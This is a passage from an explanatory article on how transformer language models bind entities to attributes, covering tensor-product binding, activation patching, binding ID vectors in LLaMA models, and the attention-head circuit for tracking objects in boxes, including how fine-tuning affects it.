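# How Language Models Bind Entities to Attributes and Variables to Values

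## What binding is and how it is tested inside a model

In research on language models, binding means representing which attribute or value belongs to which entity or variable in a text. Someone who reads "a green square and a blue circle" knows that the square is the green one. Similarly, a program with the lines "x = 4" and "y = 7" pairs each name with a number. Researchers who work on artificial networks borrowed the term from psychology, where the binding problem is the question of how people attach the features they see to the right objects.

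"A green square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a green circle" contain exactly the same words. A model that registered only which words occurred would be in the same internal state after either text, and could only guess the colour of the square. The number of possible pairings grows quickly with the number of objects. Seven objects can go into seven boxes, one each, in 5,040 ways, and all 5,040 descriptions use the same words. A language model also receives the order of the words, so its input determines which pairing is correct. The problem is to explain how the network represents that pairing internally by the time a question arrives.

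A model has to represent a pairing that a text introduces in its activations, the vectors it computes anew for each input, because training fixes the weights. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an example that needs knowledge from both the weights and the text. A short text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. The weights encode the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but Bob's pairing with Thailand holds only in this text, and the next one may put him in France.

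### An older dispute about networks

People doubted that neural networks could bind at all long before language models existed. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that pass activity along weighted connections. Suppose such a network represents the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally by switching on a set of features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary switches on the same set.

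Adding finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would require about as many features as the language has sentences. If features instead combine by grammatical rules, they argued, the network merely implements a classical symbol system, and connectionism offers no separate theory of thought.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) divides a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them, and gives each role and filler a vector. He binds filler f to role r by taking their tensor product, f ⊗ r, which is a grid containing the product of each number in f with each number in r. He represents several bindings at once by adding their grids.

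For example, let the shapes be roles and the colours be fillers, with green = (2, 1), blue = (1, 3), square = (1, 1) and circle = (1, −1).

| Grid | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| green ⊗ square | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| blue ⊗ circle | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| Sum for "green square, blue circle" | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| Sum for "blue square, green circle" | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

The two texts now have different representations, whereas simply adding the four word vectors would give both texts the same one. We can find the colour of the square by taking the dot product of each row of the sum with the square's vector. For "green square, blue circle", the rows give 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2. The result, (4, 2), is twice the vector for green, because the squared length of (1, 1) is two. Using the circle's vector instead gives (2, 6), which is twice the vector for blue.

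Recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are orthogonal (their dot product is zero). If the circle had the vector (1, 0) instead, the same procedure for the square would give (5, 5), or (2.5, 2.5) after halving, which is green plus half of blue. Smolensky calls this leakage "intrusion". Its size is the dot product of the two roles divided by the squared length of the role being unbound, here 1/2. He also proves that if the role vectors are linearly independent, unbinding with a suitably corrected vector still gives exact recovery. In the overlapping case that vector is (0, 1), which ignores the circle and returns green exactly. A space of d dimensions can hold only d linearly independent roles, so with more roles than that, some bindings can no longer be recovered exactly.

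Smolensky thus showed that a network can hold structured pairings in a sum of vectors. We need experiments to find out whether a network does something similar when nobody designed it to, and training might well find another scheme. Feng and Steinhardt report one that adds a tag, the binding ID, to both members of a pair instead of multiplying them together.

### What a transformer can move, and in which direction

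Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and different layers can use different subspaces (sets of directions) without interfering with one another.

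Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head computes a query vector for the receiving token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it might copy from. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, normalises the results so that they sum to one, and uses them as weights when copying the values. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where a head copies from, while values separately determine what it copies. This separation matters for binding because a head can find a token by one piece of information and bring back another. The rest of each layer is a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one token at a time.

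Attention in these models lets a token receive information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) points out that in a clause such as "Tim loves tea", a head can copy information about Tim to the token "tea", but nothing can copy information about tea back to the token "Tim". So the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name that contains information about tea, and must find the answer another way.

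### Objects in boxes

Many of the experiments use text about objects in boxes. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) devised a task in which a description puts objects into boxes, a series of operations changes the contents, and the model has to infer the final state. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) removed the operations to make a static version that tests only binding. Each object is a single token, and the boxes are labelled with random letters. There are seven boxes, so guessing among the seven is right about 14% of the time.

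They also reversed the word order in the descriptions. Kim and Schuster wrote "Box F contains the apple", so a prompt ending in "Box F contains the" repeats part of the text word for word, and a model could succeed by finding the longest match and copying what came next. Changing the description to "The apple is in Box F" removes that shortcut.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, use the same format: "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and so on up to seven pairs, followed by "Box Z contains the". They point out that the first object is always in the first box and the second object in the second, so this format cannot distinguish a tag that marks a pair from an index that only counts the order of mention.

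### Reading activations and replacing them

The easiest way to look for a binding is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as which box the stone is in, from the model's activations. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain the property in a form the classifier can extract.

A classifier's ability to extract a property from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that property, because later layers may not perform the same extraction. As Elhage and colleagues note, information stays in the residual stream until a layer deletes it, so the stream can hold a lot of information that doesn't affect the answer. Properties can also be correlated. Boxes that come later in the text have both a higher order index and a later token position, so a probe trained to detect one may be detecting the other. Dai and colleagues found a direction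 along which entities are arranged in order of mention, but acknowledged that this order might be present without affecting binding. To find out whether it did, they had to change the activations and observe the output.

The standard way to test binding inside a model is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on another text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues choose the two texts so that the new output shows what information the activation contained.

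The original input lists four people with the food or drink that each one loves: Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea. The question is what Tim loves. The model answers "tea". In the counterfactual input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves, so the answer is "pie". Each name and its food, such as Ann and ale, form an entity group. The name in the question is the query entity, and the food that answers it is the target entity. The experimenters run the model on the counterfactual input and save the last token's residual stream vector at a chosen layer. Then they run the model on the original input, replace the last token's vector at that layer with the saved one, and run the remaining layers. Those layers can still attend to the original text because only the last token's vector was replaced.

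- If the output is still "tea", the vector at that layer does not yet hold anything that decides the answer.
- If it is "jam", the vector carried a place in the list. Ann's group came second in the counterfactual, and the second group in the original is Joe and jam.
- "Ale" means that it carried the name in the question, because Ann goes with ale in the original.
- "Pie" means that it carried a reference to pie, or else simply the finished answer "pie". This patch cannot tell those two apart, and it takes a further experiment to do so.

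Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the test on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with lists of twenty groups. They found that binding information gathers at the last token in layers 16 to 18. When the counterfactual question concerned the first or last group, the patched model answered by position, as in the "jam" case. So for those groups, the last token carries the order index, and the model uses it to retrieve the answer. A probe could have shown that the index was present, but not that the answer depends on it. In the middle of the list, position alone explains only about 20% of the outputs.

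When a patch changes the activation at an earlier token, later tokens normally take in the change and pass it on. The experiment then can't separate what the patched token stores from what the model later computes from it. Feng and Steinhardt prevent this by freezing the activations at the other names and countries in the text at their original values, so that any change in the answer comes from the replaced activation itself.

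Overwriting a whole vector replaces the information being tested along with everything else in the vector. A subspace intervention replaces only the part inside a chosen subspace. If x is the original vector, x′ the counterfactual one and P the projection onto the subspace, the new vector is x + P(x′ − x). Choosing the subspace is the hard part. Dai and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most, and then push activations along one of these directions. Others learn the directions by specifying the answer the patched model should give and using an optimiser to adjust the subspace until the model gives it. This search has so much freedom that it may find directions that work only for the prompts used in training, so the directions have to be tested on new prompts.

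It also makes sense to test vectors that come from simple averages on entities that weren't used to compute them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test with two entity-attribute pairs and a query about the first. The test subtracts the average vector for queries about the first pair at the query token, adds the average for queries about the second, and counts how often the model switches to the second pair's attribute. It uses half of the entities to compute the averages and the other half to count the switches.

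These methods locate information in a model, while path patching traces how it moves by changing only what one component passes to one other component. Prakash and colleagues pair each text about objects in boxes with a noise text that has random labels, objects and query, then replace the signal along a single path with the one from the noise text. The score is the relative change in the probability of the right answer, (p_patch − p_org)/p_org. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, gives a score of −0.75. The search starts with the heads that act directly on the output and keeps those with the most negative scores. It then looks for the heads that feed into these, and continues backwards through the model.

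The result is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that together carry out the behaviour. To test it, researchers replace the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output and measure accuracy again. The circuit's faithfulness is its accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy. All the MLP layers stay in place during this test, so a faithfulness of 1 would mean that the chosen heads are enough to move the information around when all the MLPs are present.

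Finding a circuit shows which parts of a network matter but not what they compute. To test a hypothesis about the computation, researchers write it as a causal model, a small program with named variables, and check whether the program is a causal abstraction of the network. For the text about Ann and her ale, one program might have a single variable for the place of the group being asked about, and another a single variable for the name in the query. The experimenter makes the same interchange on the variable in the program and on the matching activations in the network, then compares the outputs over many pairs of texts. Matching outputs support the program only for the texts tested, and rival programs can easily give the same outputs on short texts. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, much of the earlier support for retrieval by place came from contexts with two or three groups, where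 almost every group is either the first or the last.

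## Binding ID vectors in a task about people and capital cities

Feng and Steinhardt worked with short texts, most about only two people. They wanted to know what a model stores at a name and at a country so that it can pair them later. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) credits them with first proposing that models tag both members of a pair with the same ID.

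The main model was LLaMA-30B, which Meta released in 2023, and the main task was CAPITALS. Each text in this task repeats the template "Alice lives in the capital city of France" with a different name and country each time, such as Bob and Thailand. A question about one of the people follows. If it is about Bob, the prompt ends with "Bob lives in the city of", and the model should continue with "Bangkok". Every name, country and capital is a single token.

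Feng and Steinhardt sampled 100 texts and asked about every person in each. They compared only the probabilities of the capitals that could be answers, so random guessing scores 0.5 when there are two people. LLaMA-30B leans towards the country that comes later in the text, whoever the question is about. To correct for this, they subtracted the median log probability for answers at each position from the log probability of each answer at that position. Suppose that Paris gets −2 and Bangkok −1.5 when the question is about Alice. If the medians are −3 for the first position (Paris) and −1 for the second (Bangkok), the corrected values are +1 and −0.5, so Paris is taken as the model's answer.

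### Four steps and two predictions

Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis has four steps:

1. For each pair, the model constructs an ID that doesn't depend on which name or country the pair contains. Two pairs get the IDs 0 and 1.
2. At the name, the model stores the name and the pair's ID.
3. At the country, it stores the country and the same ID.
4. When a question mentions a person, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches that person's.

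They add that the activations at these tokens contain nothing else that affects the answer. The activation at name e in pair k behaves like Γ_E(e, k), and that at country a in pair k like Γ_A(a, k). So the activation at "France" encodes France and the ID 0, but not Alice.

A model could also do the task by having an attention head copy "Alice" forward to the token "France", then later searching for the country that has Alice's name attached. Feng and Steinhardt call this sort of scheme direct binding. The two schemes give different results when an experimenter replaces the activation at one token with one from another text.

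In a second text, Carol lives in Italy and Dan lives in Japan. The experimenter saves the activations at "Italy" from every layer and uses them to replace those at "France" in the first text, keeping everything else frozen. Under direct binding, the new activations would be tied to Carol's name, so the model would find no match when asked about Alice. If they contain only Italy and the ID 0, the model should answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. Feng and Steinhardt call this second prediction factorizability, and LLaMA-30B behaved as it predicts.

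Replacing a name also works. If Carol's activations replace Alice's, the model treats Carol as the person who lives in France. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the name and the country, the model answered questions about the new name with the new country, and its predictions for questions about the old name were roughly uniform. They found that the token right after a name also carries some of its binding information, so "the name" in all these experiments means the name token and the one after it.

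Factorizability does not rule out that the model pairs names with countries by position, since Italy and France both came first in their texts, in the same position. The second prediction, position independence, is that moving an activation to another position does not change what it is bound to.

### Moving an activation without changing it

Testing this means changing an activation's position without changing its contents. This is possible in LLaMA models because they use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which apply position only when an attention head compares a query with a key. It would be impossible in transformers that add a position vector to each token's embedding at the start, because the position then mixes with everything else in the residual stream.

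Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go!*, give a clear description of the method. The model cuts each query and key into chunks of two numbers and rotates each chunk by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest chunk turns by one radian per token, and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that. For a chunk that turns by g per token, a query q at position i and a key k at position j contribute

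qᵀ ρ((j − i)g) k

to the attention score, where ρ is a rotation by the angle in brackets. Only the distance between the two tokens enters the formula. The value vectors don't rotate at all.

An experimenter can therefore change the rotation of the key at "France" without changing the activation there. If France is at position 9 and Thailand at position 19, rotating France's key by 19g instead of 9g makes later tokens attend to France as if it were at position 19.

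Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other one token at a time until they had exchanged places, then did the same with the two countries. If the model paired names and countries by position, a complete exchange would have reversed its answers. Exchanging the names had almost no effect. Exchanging the countries changed the log probabilities slightly and gradually, with a country becoming more probable as it moved later in the text, whichever person the question was about.

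They treat this trend as a bias on top of the binding mechanism, and suggest that it comes from RoPE, whose inventors said it makes attention decay with distance. Barbero and colleagues cast doubt on that explanation. The decay appears when queries and keys are constant vectors, which is rare in practice. When queries and keys are random Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance. Barbero and colleagues also prove that for any query and any distance, some key gets the most attention at that distance. They studied Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so LLaMA-30B might still have heads whose attention decays. But RoPE doesn't guarantee such decay, and nobody has established where the bias comes from.

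There is still good reason to call it a bias, because correcting for it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The median correction uses only averages over all questions, and Feng and Steinhardt mention another method, which gives every country the same apparent position. If the corrected model still answers correctly, it must be getting the pairing from the activations.

Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that factorizability and position independence together imply the binding ID mechanism. In the example of Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, suppose we replace France's activation with that of a Thailand that came first in another text, and Thailand's with that of a France that came second. By factorizability, the model now places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. If we then swap the apparent positions of the two countries, so that France again comes before Thailand, the model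 still places Alice in Bangkok, by position independence. It links her to Thailand because both activations come from the first pair in their original texts. Given the trend in the countries' log probabilities, position independence holds only approximately, and so does the conclusion.

Changing a key's rotation also does not affect what earlier layers wrote into the activation, which could include a record that this country came first. So the ID may itself be an order index, as Dai and colleagues argue.

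### Adding and subtracting the tag

Nothing so far says how an activation combines its content with its ID. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model simply adds two vectors:

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Here f is the content vector for the name or country, and b is the binding vector for the ID. Names and countries have separate binding vectors, so each ID k has two, b_E(k) for names and b_A(k) for countries.

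Addition works in the capitals task because each token has its own vector, and the binding vector only has to mark which tokens go together. It failed for the green square and the blue circle because all the words were added into a single vector.

An experimenter can't observe b_A(0) or b_A(1) directly, because adding the same vector to every binding vector and subtracting it from every content vector would leave the activations unchanged. That shift wouldn't change the difference Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0) either. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by taking the activation at the second country in one text, subtracting the activation at the first country in another, and averaging over 500 samples. Any country can appear in either place, so the content should roughly cancel out. They estimated Δ_E(1) for names in the same way.

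In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. The first identifies the word and the second is the tag. France is 5 and Thailand is 6, and the tag is 1 for the first person-country pair and −1 for the second. In one text France comes first and Thailand second, and in another they swap places. The first-listed countries are then (5, 1) and (6, 1), which average to (5.5, 1), while the second-listed ones average to (5.5, −1). Subtracting the first average from the second gives (0, −2), which is just the difference between the tags, because the country numbers cancel.

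Adding (0, −2) to France and subtracting it from Thailand swaps their tags. This toy model answers a question by selecting the country with the same tag as the person.

| | Original | Countries' tags exchanged | All tags exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| France | (5, 1) | (5, −1) | (5, −1) |
| Bob | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Thailand | (6, −1) | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |
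| Answer for Alice | Paris | Bangkok | Paris |
| Answer for Bob | Bangkok | Paris | Bangkok |

Exchanging the tags on one side reverses the answers, but exchanging them on both sides restores the original answers, even though every activation has changed.

Feng and Steinhardt did the same to LLaMA-30B, using a difference vector for every layer, and called this a mean intervention. They measured accuracy against the original text, so a complete reversal scores zero.

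| Vectors exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Names and countries | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The low scores show that the model chose the other person's capital almost every time. If the added vectors had merely damaged the activations, the model would have guessed, and accuracy would have been about 0.5. The last row is the best evidence that names and countries carry matching tags, since the second change undid the effect of the first. Feng and Steinhardt also tried vectors of the same length in random directions, and accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, so the effect depends on the direction of the vectors and not just their length.

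ONEHOP, a harder version of the task, tests whether the intervention does more than change which capital the model copies out at the end. The question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to go from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. Feng and Steinhardt used the larger LLaMA-65B, which scored 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people without intervention. Exchanging the vectors on one side lowered the scores to between 0.24 and 0.28, and exchanging them on both sides brought the scores back to 0.71 and 0.77.

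A model that followed the reversed pairing but made as many mistakes as before would score 0.27 and 0.21. The observed scores are close to these values, so LLaMA-65B seems to reason from the altered pairing about as well as from the original one.

### Which vectors work as IDs

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether a model has a fixed set of binding vectors, one for each pair, or can treat a whole range of vectors as IDs. They used LLaMA-13B, which needs less computation than larger models. They first subtracted the difference vectors from the second name and country, which gave both pairs the same ID and reduced accuracy to chance. Then they added new vectors to each pair and checked whether the model could tell the pairs apart again.

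Feng and Steinhardt built new binding ID vectors from the differences they had measured in texts with three pairs. Each new vector has the form ηΔ(1) + νΔ(2), with the same η and ν for the name and its country. The model's own three IDs have the coordinates (η, ν) = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). They fixed the coordinates of one pair and moved the other pair over a grid.

Accuracy stayed around 50% when the two pairs had nearby coordinates and was consistently high when they were far apart. This held for points between the model's own IDs, points well outside the triangle that those IDs form, and even negative coefficients. LLaMA-13B can therefore use IDs that it would probably never produce for these texts, as long as they are in the right subspace and far enough apart.

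Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare the binding vectors, since an attention score could easily measure how similar two vectors are. They didn't look for these heads, and their experiments treat the step that answers the question as a black box.

The binding vectors are also a problem for researchers who try to understand a model by finding directions that stand for recognisable things. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that such vectors may encode information by reference and so have no meaning of their own. A direction that marks "the same pair as that other token" does not correspond to anything in the text, so a researcher could easily dismiss it as noise.

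In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) estimated difference vectors again in a newer model, Tulu-2-13B, and warned that these averages could contain systematic errors that contribute nothing to binding. For instance, the second country always has more text before it than the first, and averaging over countries doesn't remove that difference. A successful exchange shows that the vector contains the tag, but the vector may also contain other things.

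### Other tasks and other models

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the vectors are specific to one task or apply to binding in general by taking them from several tasks and using them in CAPITALS. With three pairs, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. They first removed the binding information that CAPITALS produces, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then added the difference vectors from another task.

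| Source of the vectors | What the source texts pair | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Names and countries, one sentence per pair | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | Names and countries, all the names first | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | Names and foods | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| BIOS | Names and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random directions | – | 0.31 |
| Nothing added back | – | 0.30 |

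The first row shows how much accuracy the procedure can restore with the task's own vectors, and vectors from PARALLEL restore almost as much. In PARALLEL, a single sentence lists all the people and then all the countries, with "respectively" at the end. A name and its country no longer share a clause, so the vectors can't just be marking which clause a word is in. SHAPES differs more from CAPITALS, because its entities are colours and its attributes are shapes, but its vectors still work fairly well.

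The result for BIOS may be weak because its attributes are about a sentence long, which spreads the information over many tokens. Feng and Steinhardt therefore didn't expect interventions on the attribute to work there. The experiment provides little evidence about whether models use the same tags for longer descriptions.

They suggest from these results that LLaMA-30B may reserve a subspace for binding, whatever the task. But the tasks all begin with the same instruction, and in all of them the first entity goes with the first attribute, the second with the second, and so on. Vectors that encoded only the order of mention would transfer just as well.

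Feng and Steinhardt also ran mean interventions on models of various sizes from the LLaMA family and from Pythia, another family of open models. With three pairs they shifted the tags in a circle. If Alice, Bob and Carol have the tags 0, 1 and 2, Alice gets Bob's tag, Bob gets Carol's and Carol gets Alice's. Each question should then retrieve the next person's country. The general formula for the names is

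Z_E(k) → Z_E(k) + Δ_E(π(k)) − Δ_E(k)

where Z_E(k) is the activation at the k-th name and π(k) is its new ID. The larger the model, the more reliably its answers followed the shift, and every sufficiently large model in both families showed the mechanism. People often expect larger models to be harder to interpret, and here the larger models had the clearer structure. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that large models trained separately may converge on the same ways of representing things.

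Large size doesn't seem to be a requirement in itself. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports results for small networks trained only on a binding task with two pairs. One was a twelve-layer transformer with the same layout as GPT-2 Small, and another was a plain MLP with no attention heads. When the experimenters swapped the average vectors at the query token, both networks switched to the other attribute 100% of the time.

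The variety of the training data mattered more. The switch rate was only 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens, and close to 100% for all the larger vocabularies. It fell to 44% when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Associations between particular tokens are apparently enough when a network is trained on the same few words in the same roles, while training on new pairings of many words encourages it to learn a tag that works for any of them. The effect of size in LLaMA and Pythia may then reflect how much of their very mixed training data the larger models learn from, though nobody has tested this.

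Besides pairs, Feng and Steinhardt tested statements with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". Each question gives two of the terms and asks for the third. They tried all six ways of choosing which term stays fixed, which identifies the statement and which is the answer. Without an intervention, accuracy was 1.00 in all six cases. Exchanging the vectors on one side reduced it to between 0.00 and 0.03, and exchanging them on both sides restored it to at least 0.99.

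These numbers are even cleaner than those for CAPITALS, perhaps because the model only has to copy the answer rather than look up a capital. In the tested texts, however, both statements share the fixed term. If Carol and Samuel are both from Italy, the name alone determines the hobby. The results show that any two of the three terms can carry matching tags, but not how a model combines two clues when neither is enough by itself, as it would have to if the text also mentioned a Carol from Japan.

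### How far the evidence reaches

All the main experiments use two or three pairs, and tags for "first" and "second" are easy to keep apart. A longer list needs more tags in the same subspace, and the geometry experiment showed that nearby tags are easy to confuse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also use other information when the list is longer.

The texts also come from templates, with every name in the same grammatical position. Averaging depends on this because an experimenter has to know which tokens correspond across texts. In ordinary prose, a person may appear several times, sometimes only as "she", and an attribute may be a whole phrase. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used short stories about two people, which are closer to ordinary prose.

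Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, adapted the intervention to four models newer than LLaMA and Pythia, from the Gemma and Llama families, using texts about objects in boxes. When they changed the binding information inside the relevant attention heads, the models' attention moved to the corresponding object, so newer models appear to use binding IDs too. In the Gemma models, the information showed up clearly in both the queries and the keys of these heads, while in the Llama models it was mostly in the keys.

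### Multiple-choice labels

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which a model doesn't use binding IDs. The prompt lists two options for classifying a film review, "Positive" and "Negative", each labeled with a letter, and then gives the review. Because the options come first, the model has to pair labels with options before it processes the review that determines the answer. LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task in this unusual order, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions.

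In one text, the label C goes with "Negative" and A with "Positive". In the other, the options are in the same order but the labels are swapped. Under the binding ID hypothesis, the activations at "Negative" should contain the option and the ID 0 in both texts, so copying them from one text to the other should make no difference.

Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from each line, working backwards from the last token. Copying only the token "ative" and the whitespace token after it was enough to reverse nearly all the answers. Those two tokens are identical in both texts, so their activations had to differ because of the labels earlier in the line. Tulu-13B had evidently copied each label forward and stored it with the option. This is direct binding, which factorizability ruled out for CAPITALS.

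It isn't clear why the two cases differ. They involve different models as well as different tasks, so the extra training might be responsible. But Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found binding vectors in Tulu-2-13B, which has had similar training, when the text was about people and their countries, jobs and favourite foods. The multiple-choice format is therefore the more likely cause.

Models may also handle multiple choice differently when the question comes first, as it normally does. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to read out the winning option and its letter. The probes could read the winning option's place in the list right after the last option, in the middle layers, but could read its letter only near the point where the model answers, in the late layers.

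To separate the option from its letter, the researchers shuffled the letters and left the options in place. Probes at the end of the list could still identify the winning option but no longer its letter, while probes next to the answer could identify the letter. The models seem to choose an option first and then connect it to its letter. Tulu-13B couldn't have worked in that order, because both options came before the review.

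## The circuit for objects in boxes and what fine-tuning does to it

Binding ID vectors describe what a model stores at the entities and attributes in a text, but Feng and Steinhardt did not examine the step in which the model answers the question. Prakash and colleagues traced that step in LLaMA-7B, using descriptions of seven boxes with one object each. They also asked whether fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on more specific data, changes how the model does the task.

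Prakash and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations that users had shared. Goat-7B was trained on synthetic arithmetic problems using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They made the third, FLoat-7B, themselves by training on Goat's data without LoRA.

On 500 box prompts, LLaMA-7B was right 66% of the time and Vicuna 67%, while Goat and FLoat, both fine-tuned on arithmetic, reached 82%. It is surprising that fine-tuning on arithmetic helps a model track what is in a box, but Kim and Schuster had already seen a similar effect in models trained on code.

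### Finding the circuit

The researchers used path patching on 300 prompts and found four groups of heads. The group that acts directly on the output attends mostly to the correct object. Path patching ranks heads but gives no cut-off, so the researchers had to choose how many to keep and settled on 90.

Some of these were redundant. A head can look useless simply because others do the same job, so Prakash and colleagues tested each head v after removing a set K of other heads from its group, chosen so that v would matter more without them. With F for the circuit's accuracy, the contribution of v is

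(F(without K) − F(without K and v)) / F(without K and v)

They dropped every head that contributed less than 1%, which left 72.

| Group | Token where it acts | Heads | Layers | Full model's accuracy without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | Box label in the description | 5 | 8–12 | 0.58 |
| Position detectors | Box label in the question | 20 | 1–13 | 0.04 |
| Position transmitters | Last token | 7 | 11–19 | 0.23 |
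| Value fetchers | Last token | 40 | 14–29 | 0.19 |

A head counts once for every token where it acts. For example, head 23 in layer 11 is in three of the groups. The circuit alone was as accurate as the full model, a faithfulness of 1.00. Random circuits with the same number of heads at each token got almost nothing right.

Heads outside the circuit also contribute. Without the value fetchers, the circuit never answers correctly, but the full model is still right 19% of the time. Either the search missed some heads, or the model has backup heads that become active only when the usual ones are gone.

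### One question through the four groups

Take a prompt that begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and ends "Box F contains the".

The structure readers act at the F in the description. They attend mainly to tokens in their own clause and write the result into the residual stream at F. The position detectors act at the F in the question. They attend to the earlier F, copy information from it, and write the correct object's position in the list. The position transmitters then copy this position to the last token, "the".

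Information about the place travels through value vectors until the later layers, where the value fetchers use it to form their queries. This makes them attend to "apple", and they copy the object from there to the output.

The model passes along a position, then retrieves the object from the token "apple" itself. It could instead have stored the object at the F in the description, since that F comes after "apple", and passed the object along the same route.

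A separate experiment supports this route. Prakash and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to a chosen earlier token in all layers, then lifted the block layer by layer to see when accuracy recovered. Accuracy depended on the last token attending to the label in the question during the early layers and to the correct object during the later ones. Blocking a randomly chosen token did not reduce accuracy.

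The structure readers are the least certain part of this account. Removing them lowers the full model's score by only 8 points. The first structure reader is in layer 8, and eight of the twenty position detectors are in that layer or earlier. Those eight are too early to receive anything from the structure readers, so they must get their input some other way.

### What each group carries

To find out what information the heads carry, the researchers used interchange interventions in which each hypothesis predicted a different answer.

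In the original text of their example, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the other text, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C.

| Question in the other text | Patched answer | What the heads carry |
|---|---|---|
| Box B | Cup | The object itself |
| Box Y | Pot | The label in the question |
| Box C | Cross | The place in the list (third) |

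Testing every combination of heads would take too long, so Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking (DCM), which learns the combination. It gives each head a number W, near 1 if the head keeps its own output and near 0 if it gets the patched one. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers to minimise

−logit(target) + λ Σ(1 − W)

where the target is the answer that the hypothesis predicts. The second term, with λ = 0.01, penalises every patched head, so the method looks for a small set that works together.

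All 40 value fetchers carried the object. Five of the seven transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors carried the place. Patching these subsets on new examples confirmed the roles. The structure readers didn't respond clearly to any of the three tests, and their name comes only from where they attend.

"Place" could mean the distance in tokens from the start of the text or the order index. To separate the two, the researchers changed the text that supplied the patch and counted how often the transmitters still produced the predicted object. They did so 35% of the time when a filler sentence before the list moved every token later without changing the boxes' order indices, and 38% of the time when extra words separated an object from its box. The rate fell to 25% when an extra clause about another box at the start changed the order indices.

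The transmitters therefore seem to carry something close to an order index, and Dai and colleagues later looked for the directions that encode it. But the wording also matters, since the prediction held only 16% of the time when the relevant clause read "Box C contains the disk" instead of "the disk is in Box C", and 18% of the time when the clause said that the wheel was *not* in the box. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model counts the pairings from the start and also tracks what kind of relation each one is.

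Even 38% is low for a test in which the heads are supposed to determine the answer. This fits what Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found, that models don't rely on position alone.

### The same circuit in the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had built a new mechanism by running LLaMA-7B's circuit with each fine-tuned model's weights, keeping the same heads at the same tokens. A new mechanism should make the circuit fail in Goat or FLoat. They also searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch and ran those circuits in all four models.

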